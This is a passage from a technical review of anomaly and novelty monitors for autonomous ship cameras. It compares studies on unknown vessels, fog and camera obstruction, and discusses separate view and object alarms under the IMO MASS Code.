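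A harder test leaves one type of vessel out of the training images and then checks whether the monitor flags it. In *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021) did this with computer-made overhead images of vessels to measure how a classifier responds to a rare type. They noted that few researchers had applied such monitors to ships. Their results would not carry over directly to a ship's camera near the waterline, which never records the deck outline visible from above.

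*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite radar images, so fog and darkness are not factors. But the test includes another change of appearance, because the two image collections come from different satellites, one resolving details of about 1.5 metres and the other about 20 metres. Both collections contain cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels.

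The test of unknown objects left one of the three types out of training and measured how well several scores separated it from the other two. The test covered six networks, and the table gives the AUROC of the best network for each score. The distance score is the distance to the nearest class average.

| Type left out | Collection | Softmax | Dropout variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 1.5 m | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
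| Fishing vessel | 1.5 m | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Tanker | 1.5 m | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Cargo ship | 20 m | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Fishing vessel | 20 m | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Tanker | 20 m | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Distance worked best in four of the six cases, but its scores ranged from 0.88 for tankers in one collection to 0.48, no better than guessing, for tankers in the other. These figures also overstate performance, since picking the best of six networks requires knowing the answers in advance. In half of the cases, even the best softmax result was below 0.5, meaning the network was usually more confident about the unknown ships than about the known ones.

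Dropout performed close to chance throughout. Awais and colleagues expected this, because they applied dropout only to the small final stage of a network whose other settings were fixed. Becktor and colleagues applied it inside a network they had trained on ships, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the gain from dropout on SHIPS was on images unrelated to the sea, and no result yet shows a similar gain for an unfamiliar vessel.

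In a separate test, Awais and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other, with all three ship types known. One network trained on the coarse images classified 64% of the ships in the fine ones correctly, but it did so by labelling almost every ship as cargo, and it recognised none of the tankers or fishing vessels. The distance scores were often close to chance at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC near 0.5.

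These two tests don't show whether the 0.88 for tankers would hold for images from a different satellite. Finding out would take a third test that leaves a type out of training and uses images from the other collection.

### One sentence about the scene

The methods described so far measure pixels or network features. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that works on words. It is the alarm stage of a larger system for a five-metre research boat, which they also tested in a Norwegian harbour.

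A vision–language model, a program trained on images and text together, first describes the camera image in one sentence. The instruction asks for objects and hazards that matter for navigation and excludes the boat itself and the people on it. A second model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The monitor compares the new embedding, e, with the stored embeddings of 1,000 normal scenes, e₁ to e₁₀₀₀:

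score = 1 − max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| × |e|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The score depends only on the most similar normal scene.

To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 normal scenes against the other 999 and took the value that 95% of the scores did not exceed. This was 0.2375, so the monitor raises an alarm when no normal scene has a similarity of at least 0.7625. The numbers in this example are invented:

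| Image | Sentence | Most similar normal sentence | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry in fog | A ferry is crossing ahead in fog | A ferry is crossing ahead | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Container nearby | A shipping container is floating ahead | A buoy is floating ahead | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ferry, with a distant container | A ferry is crossing on calm water | A ferry is crossing ahead | 0.93 | 0.07 |

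Only the nearby container sets off an alarm. The fog removed most of the ferry's contrast but changed just two words of the model's sentence. A vision–language model has learnt from a wide range of photographs, including many taken in bad weather, and will probably write "ferry" as long as it still recognises one. The later stages receive only the sentence, so they get no information about how the fog changed the edges and shades.

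Describing scenes in words also makes it easier to add new conditions to the normal set. In the earlier distance example, adding foggy ferries to the training images stretched the accepted region until it included the container. But adding the sentence "a ferry is crossing ahead in fog" to the stored descriptions does not bring "a shipping container is floating ahead" much closer to any of them.

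Fog can still set off an alarm if the model classifies it as the main hazard and outputs only that thick fog limits the view. Such an alarm is likely if few of the 1,000 normal scenes were foggy. An engineer could prompt the model to leave out the weather, but some crews would want a fog warning.

The last row of the example shows the main weakness: the description may leave out a container of 20 pixels, and no later stage can recover it. This is worse in a busy harbour, where one sentence has room for only a few of the objects in view. The model can also misname the container. If it writes "a barge is moored ahead", the sentence may be close to a normal one.

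Christensen and colleagues took their normal scenes from ABOSHIPS-PLUS, a collection of vessel images, and kept 100 further images for testing. They made ten anomalies by editing things such as a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers into pictures. The monitor flagged all ten, along with about 4% of the normal images.

Both rates are uncertain because the test used so few images. If the images are independent, the 95% interval is about 69% to 100% for the detection rate and about 1% to 10% for the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is also a poor measure of the monitor's quality, because the threshold was set to flag about 5% of normal scenes, and any score with a threshold set this way would give a similar rate on images from the same collection.

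The detection result is more informative, but a description is likely to mention something as conspicuous as a burning dock. Edited pictures are less of a problem here than for monitors that work on pixels. Those monitors might react to traces of the editing, which a one-sentence description would seldom mention. However, people who edit a container into a picture usually make it large enough to recognise. The difficult case at sea is a barely visible container, and ten pictures can't cover many sizes and distances.

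The monitor makes one decision every one or two seconds, including the time to send the image to a remote server. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, it would raise 72 to 144 false alarms an hour. If one decision in 1,200 involved an unknown object, as on the invented ship, and the monitor never missed one, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Christensen and colleagues accept that the test was small and used artificial hazards.

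This test also uses "unknown" differently, to mean that nothing like the scene is among the 1,000 stored sentences. The language model was almost certainly trained on many pictures and descriptions of shipping containers, so a container is not a new kind of object for it, but the monitor still flags the scene. This may be an advantage for a ship, since the alarm comes with a sentence that names the hazard.

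### The two-by-two test

Ship operators need to know how a monitor responds to known and unknown objects, each in good and bad views. The table sorts this section's studies into these four cases. Most of the studies did not report results by weather, so the left-hand column includes images taken in mixed or unstated conditions.

| | Clear view, or weather not separated | Degraded or changed view |
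|---|---|---|
| Known object | Venkatrayappa and colleagues (large ships); Yoon and colleagues; Becktor and colleagues; Ward and colleagues (from above); Awais and colleagues (radar); Christensen and colleagues | Venkatrayappa and colleagues (distant vessels, violent camera motion); Awais and colleagues (radar images from another satellite) |
| Unknown object | Venkatrayappa and colleagues (containers, wreckage, debris, a space capsule); Yoon and colleagues; Becktor and colleagues (pictures from outside the sea); Ward and colleagues (from above); Awais and colleagues (radar, one type left out); Christensen and colleagues (ten edited scenes) | none |

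None of the studies clearly fills all four cells. The rain video that Venkatrayappa and colleagues used belongs somewhere in the right-hand column, but they describe only its weather. Their program also doesn't sort known objects from unknown ones. The most recent study, by Awais and colleagues in September 2026, covers three cells but uses satellite radar instead of a camera. Christensen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work on unfamiliar scenes in images from a vessel's own camera, although the container video and the SHIPS study come close.

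Kiefer and colleagues' contests provide much better evidence about known objects in bad conditions, but they don't test novelty monitors. Some road image collections do contain unknown objects in real fog and at night.

The empty cell, a container in fog, matters because a monitor could perform perfectly in the other three and still be dangerous. A monitor that works well on clear days and switches off whenever it detects fog would accept the ferry in both views and flag the container in clear weather, but it would miss every container in fog.

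Kitware (2024), a software company, presented plans to add novelty detection to VIAME, a set of programs for analysing marine images. The stated aims are to detect new types of object, or new variants of known types, and to avoid false alarms from "novel scene conditions". New variants would include cases such as a capsized boat.

A first version of the four-cell test could use *LaRS*. An engineer could train a network without the "float" and "other" classes, treat objects in those classes as unknown, and use the frame labels for fog, rain and night to separate good views from bad. The training set would have to leave out every frame that shows one of these objects, or the network might learn to classify them as water.

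Pretraining complicates this plan, because a float is not a new kind of object to a network that has already trained on thousands of pictures of floats. In the 2025 contest on classifying the obstacles in *LaRS*, Kiefer and colleagues let teams pretrain on other collections if they disclosed it, and most strong networks are now pretrained on large general image sets. The tester would need to choose objects that are rare in those sets as well, or at least check whether the sets include them.

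The test should use one threshold, chosen on clear images of known objects, for both known and unknown objects in clear and degraded views. The results should include separate false-alarm and detection rates for clear and degraded views, because a single average could hide failures in fog behind good results on clear days.

The hardest problem is finding enough unknown objects to test on. At most about 60 of the *LaRS* test images show fog. If six of those showed a float or an "other" object and the monitor caught all six, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 54% to 100%. To measure a detection rate of 90% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 140 independent unknown objects in clear views and as many again in degraded ones. The 2021 warning off Vancouver Island covered about 35 containers, so photographs of all of them would supply a quarter of the objects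 needed for one of these two conditions.

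## Separate alarms for a poor view and an unknown object

A monitor could do well in all four cells of that test and still leave the crew unsure what caused an alarm, because a single alarm sounds the same for the ferry in fog and the container on a clear day. Engineers could instead provide a view alarm for when the camera's view is too poor and an object alarm for when something in the image is unfamiliar.

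A program can calculate the view alarm without a list of objects, using the image's contrast, brightness and sharpness, or the amount of dirt on the lens. The object alarm comes from a novelty monitor. Christensen and colleagues describe a similar split in robotics, where many monitors detect when a vision system is failing in bad weather, and some newer ones detect scenes with an unusual meaning.

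In the earlier invented example, fog caused 159 false alarms an hour, or 477 over three hours. A view alarm would sound once as the fog closed in, then stay lit until the fog cleared. The novelty score would still rise, but the crew would know why most of the object alarms were sounding.

### The four combinations

| View alarm | Object alarm | What the operator learns | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
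| off | off | The view is good and nothing unfamiliar showed up within the camera's range | Carry on |
| off | on | Something unfamiliar is visible in a good image | Look in that direction, check the radar, prepare to alter course |
| on | off | The camera cannot rule anything out | Slow down, rely on radar and a person at the window |
| on | on | The shape is an unknown object, or a known one that the weather has distorted | Slow down and treat it as an obstacle until another sensor identifies it |

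A combined alarm would sound in all of the last three rows, although the responses differ. It would work as well as two alarms when nothing was wrong, since silence would mean that both outputs were off.

Both alarms together are the hardest case to act on. A ferry in fog or a container close enough to show through it will often set off both. AIS can settle some cases, because a vessel transmitting from that direction is probably the shape in the image. A missing AIS message proves little, since containers never send one.

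### Why silence means little in fog

Operators are most likely to misread the alarms when the view alarm is on and the object alarm is silent, because they may take the silence to mean that no unknown object is there. The odds calculation for a missing radar echo also applies here. If d is the monitor's detection rate and a its false-alarm rate, silence multiplies the odds that an unknown object is in front of the camera by (1 − d)/(1 − a). The table uses the invented monitor's rates and starts from a 1% chance of an object.

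| Situation | d | a | Odds multiplied by | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 91% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| Fog, raised threshold, object still visible | 44% | 5% | 0.59 | 0.6% |
| Fog, object hidden | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1% |

On the clear day, the absence of an unknown-object alarm cuts the risk to about a tenth. When fog hides the container completely, the absence of an alarm doesn't change the risk at any threshold. The frame looks the same with or without the container, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. A display that shows a green light for "no unknown objects" should therefore turn it off when the view alarm comes on.

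### How far the camera could have seen

Whether a view is good enough depends on the size of the object. For the same 1,920-pixel, 60-degree camera as before, the number of pixels an object covers near the centre of the frame is:

pixels = 1,663 × width / distance

The factor 1,663 is 1,920 / (2 × tan 30°). Without haze, an object one metre wide at 500 metres covers 3.3 pixels. If tests showed that the ship's software needs at least 10 pixels to find an object reliably, it could reliably find the one-metre object only within 166 metres.

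Haze adds a second limit. Suppose the software also needs a brightness difference of at least 0.05 between an object and its background. In clear air, the ferry's hull differs from the sky by 0.6, and the small object differs from the water by 0.3. The haze equation gives the distance at which each difference falls to 0.05. For each object, the shorter of the two limits applies.

| Reported visibility | Range for a 100-metre ferry | Range for a one-metre object |
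|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 6.4 km | 166 m |
| 2 km | 1.3 km | 166 m |
| 200 m | 130 m | 90 m |

When visibility drops from 10 km to 2 km, the range for ferries shrinks by four-fifths, but the range for the small object stays the same because it was already short. A view alarm tuned on ferries would be off on the clear day, and the crew might assume that the camera could detect any object within several kilometres, although it could detect a small floating object only within 166 metres.

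A monitor should therefore display a distance for each size of object, such as "1 m objects: 160 m". This distance should also vary with direction, because sun glitter may ruin one side of the frame and leave the other usable. The calculation is still optimistic because it treats size and contrast as separate limits. A faint object probably has to cover more pixels than a high-contrast one before the software can find it.

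### Measuring a degraded view

The 10-pixel and 0.05 limits are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real ones. Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) made this kind of measurement for partly blocked cameras in *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction* (2023). Using daylight images from two fixed viewpoints over a lock in the port of Bremerhaven, they trained Faster R-CNN to find seven classes of ship, then ran it on 200 images containing 672 ships. In copies of these images, they covered part of each ship with a patch of blurred noise. They varied the patch's brightness, position and size, from 20% to 90% of the ship's box, which gave 176 versions of each image including the original.

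As the patches grew, correct detections fell almost linearly and missed ships increased. Wrong labels and false detections were most common when the patch covered 50% to 60% of the ship. They became rarer beyond that because the detector usually found nothing. The average F1 dropped from about 0.9 to 0.1.

The blockage also changed the meaning of the detector's confidence. On clean images, correct detections had a confidence close to 1, and lower values usually meant a wrong label or a false detection. With 60% of the ship covered, correct detections had about the same confidence as wrong labels did on clean images. Software that didn't measure the blockage could discard these correct detections as probable mistakes. This is a good reason to measure how clear the view is separately, since the detector's confidence alone can't distinguish a correct detection in a blocked view from a mistake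 in a clear one.

Costa de Oliveira and colleagues propose estimating how much of the view is blocked and looking up the F1 expected at that level. A ship or harbour with several sensors could then give less weight to a camera with a low expected score. They also want a blocked lens to count as a fault, because someone may need to clean it, whereas one ship passing in front of another needs no repair.

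The curves would not transfer directly to a ship's camera. The percentages are the share of each ship that the patch covers, but a computer at sea can measure only the share of the frame that is blocked. A salt stain on 1% of the frame could hide a distant container completely. The results also varied by class, and F1 for cargo ships stayed near 0.5 from 40% to 90% blockage, which the researchers could not explain. All the ships were known objects, so the test produced no curve for unknown objects.

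Detecting the blockage is also harder at sea because most existing methods compare the image with a fixed or known background, which a moving ship does not have. An earlier study cited by Costa de Oliveira and colleagues suggests using skewness, a measure of how lopsided the spread of pixel brightness is. Skewness needs no background for comparison, but a night scene with a few bright lamps also has a lopsided spread, so darkness might register as a dirty lens.

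### What the MASS Code asks for

Christensen and colleagues designed their system around a 2024 draft of IMO's code for autonomous ships. The adopted *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* keeps the draft's wording that an autonomous or remotely operated system "should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". The clause does not specify a method or a permitted error rate.

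The code is not yet binding. IMO plans to set up a working group in December 2026 to organise a phase of gathering experience with it. IMO intends to use the results to develop a mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by July 2030.

The code's definition of the ODD includes failed components as well as environmental conditions. If a ship's designers set a minimum visibility for the camera system, a view alarm would satisfy the clause. But a container on a clear, calm day does not cross any such limit. The object alarm fits better under another clause, which says an autonomous navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness".

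The two alarms also require different responses. When one system leaves its ODD, the ship may still be within its operational envelope, the code's term for the capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole. If radar and the crew can make up for a fogged camera, the ship is only in a degraded state. If they cannot, it should enter a preplanned fallback state and notify the people responsible. An object alarm in clear weather requires neither step, but the ship may need to change course.

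IMO also lists cases that should raise an alert, including when a critical system exceeds its ODD or is about to. As fog thickens, a steadily shrinking range estimate could warn that the system is nearing that limit.

### How much time the operator has

Under the code, crew and remote operators should have "ample time" and enough information to take control, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. Christensen and colleagues summarise the limited evidence. In one controlled study, operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one. Having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 also affected how well they took over, and a lack of decision support worsened their performance. First experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggest a takeover may need more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. For conventional merchant ships, survey respondents estimated that it takes minutes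 to respond and regain a picture of the situation, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls.

At 15 knots, a ship covers 154 metres in the 20 seconds an operator takes to gain control. If its camera can find a one-metre object only within 166 metres, the operator would gain control about a second and a half before the ship reached the object. At 5 knots, the ship would take 65 seconds to cover the same 166 metres. Displaying the camera's detection range therefore gives the crew a reason to slow down before any object appears, which a plain alarm cannot do.

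Christensen and colleagues try to have the boat manoeuvre cautiously while it waits for the operator to take over. When the novelty monitor raises an alarm, their software draws up to 15 short, straight paths across the water in the camera image. A vision–language model chooses one of them or keeps the boat where it is, and the boat moves at one knot. The operator can take over with a joystick, gaining at least half of the control immediately and all of it shortly afterwards. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones, so the boat could start moving well before a 20-second takeover was complete.

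A test on the water showed that the whole chain worked, from alarm to manoeuvre to human control. Christensen and colleagues describe their study of the handover with operators as formative, meaning that it served mainly to improve the design, so it is weak evidence about how quickly or how well a crew would take over. The boat was small, operated in a sheltered harbour and started each manoeuvre from rest. The researchers did not test one operator supervising several vessels.

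The manoeuvre is also a reason not to let the object alarm act alone, because the software chooses paths by labelling water in the same camera image. If slight fog made it label land as water, as several networks did in the *LaRS* example, some of the paths could lead ashore. A ship with a view alarm could disable camera-based manoeuvres whenever that alarm was on and instead use radar or a route checked in advance.

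### When both alarms are wrong

Two alarms that depend on the same image can fail for the same reason. A thin film of salt might dim the image too little to set off the view alarm, but enough to hide a distant container from the novelty monitor. Both alarms would then be off, wrongly suggesting to the operator that the view is clear and there is no unknown object.

Suppose the view alarm misses 10% of poor views, and the novelty monitor misses 60% of the unknown objects in them. If the errors were independent, both alarms would stay off for 6% of those objects. If the same salt film caused both errors, the share could reach 10%, but no higher, because both alarms stay off only when the view alarm has failed. So improving the view alarm lowers the worst case, even if the novelty monitor stays poor.

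The best improvement would be a check that does not depend on image statistics. If AIS and radar both show three vessels within two kilometres and the camera system finds none of them, the view is poor or the vision software has failed. This check works only where there is traffic. On an empty ocean, the ship would need a visibility meter or a person keeping watch.

A large unknown object can also set off the wrong alarm. A container so close that its steel side fills the frame could be mistaken for fog, as in the ATTA example. The view alarm might then come on while the object alarm stayed off, and the operator would blame the weather. Radar may not help when the container is only a few metres away, so a ship would need a close-range sensor such as lidar.

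The other objection is that two alarms add to the operator's work. IMO's code recommends, where practicable, "no more than one alert for one situation", and systems that keep the total number of alerts low. A container in fog would produce two alerts. Designers could reduce the conflict with this guidance by signalling fog with one alert when it begins and a light while it lasts, and by adding the current viewing range to each object alert. The code also supports separate labels, because it recommends alerts that help the operator understand the consequences and choose a response.

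A shore centre would have less freedom to report fog without an alarm. Under the code, abnormal conditions that affect more than one autonomous ship should count as alarms, so a fog bank over three supervised ships might have to trigger one. The operator would also have more false object alarms to check. The invented monitor still gave 18 an hour with its threshold raised for fog, so three such ships would produce 54. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take 18 minutes of every hour.

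Separate labels would not reduce that number, though they might help the operator decide which alarms to check first. The studies that Christensen and colleagues cite compared numbers of vessels and response times, so they give no direct evidence on whether two labelled alarms work better than one.
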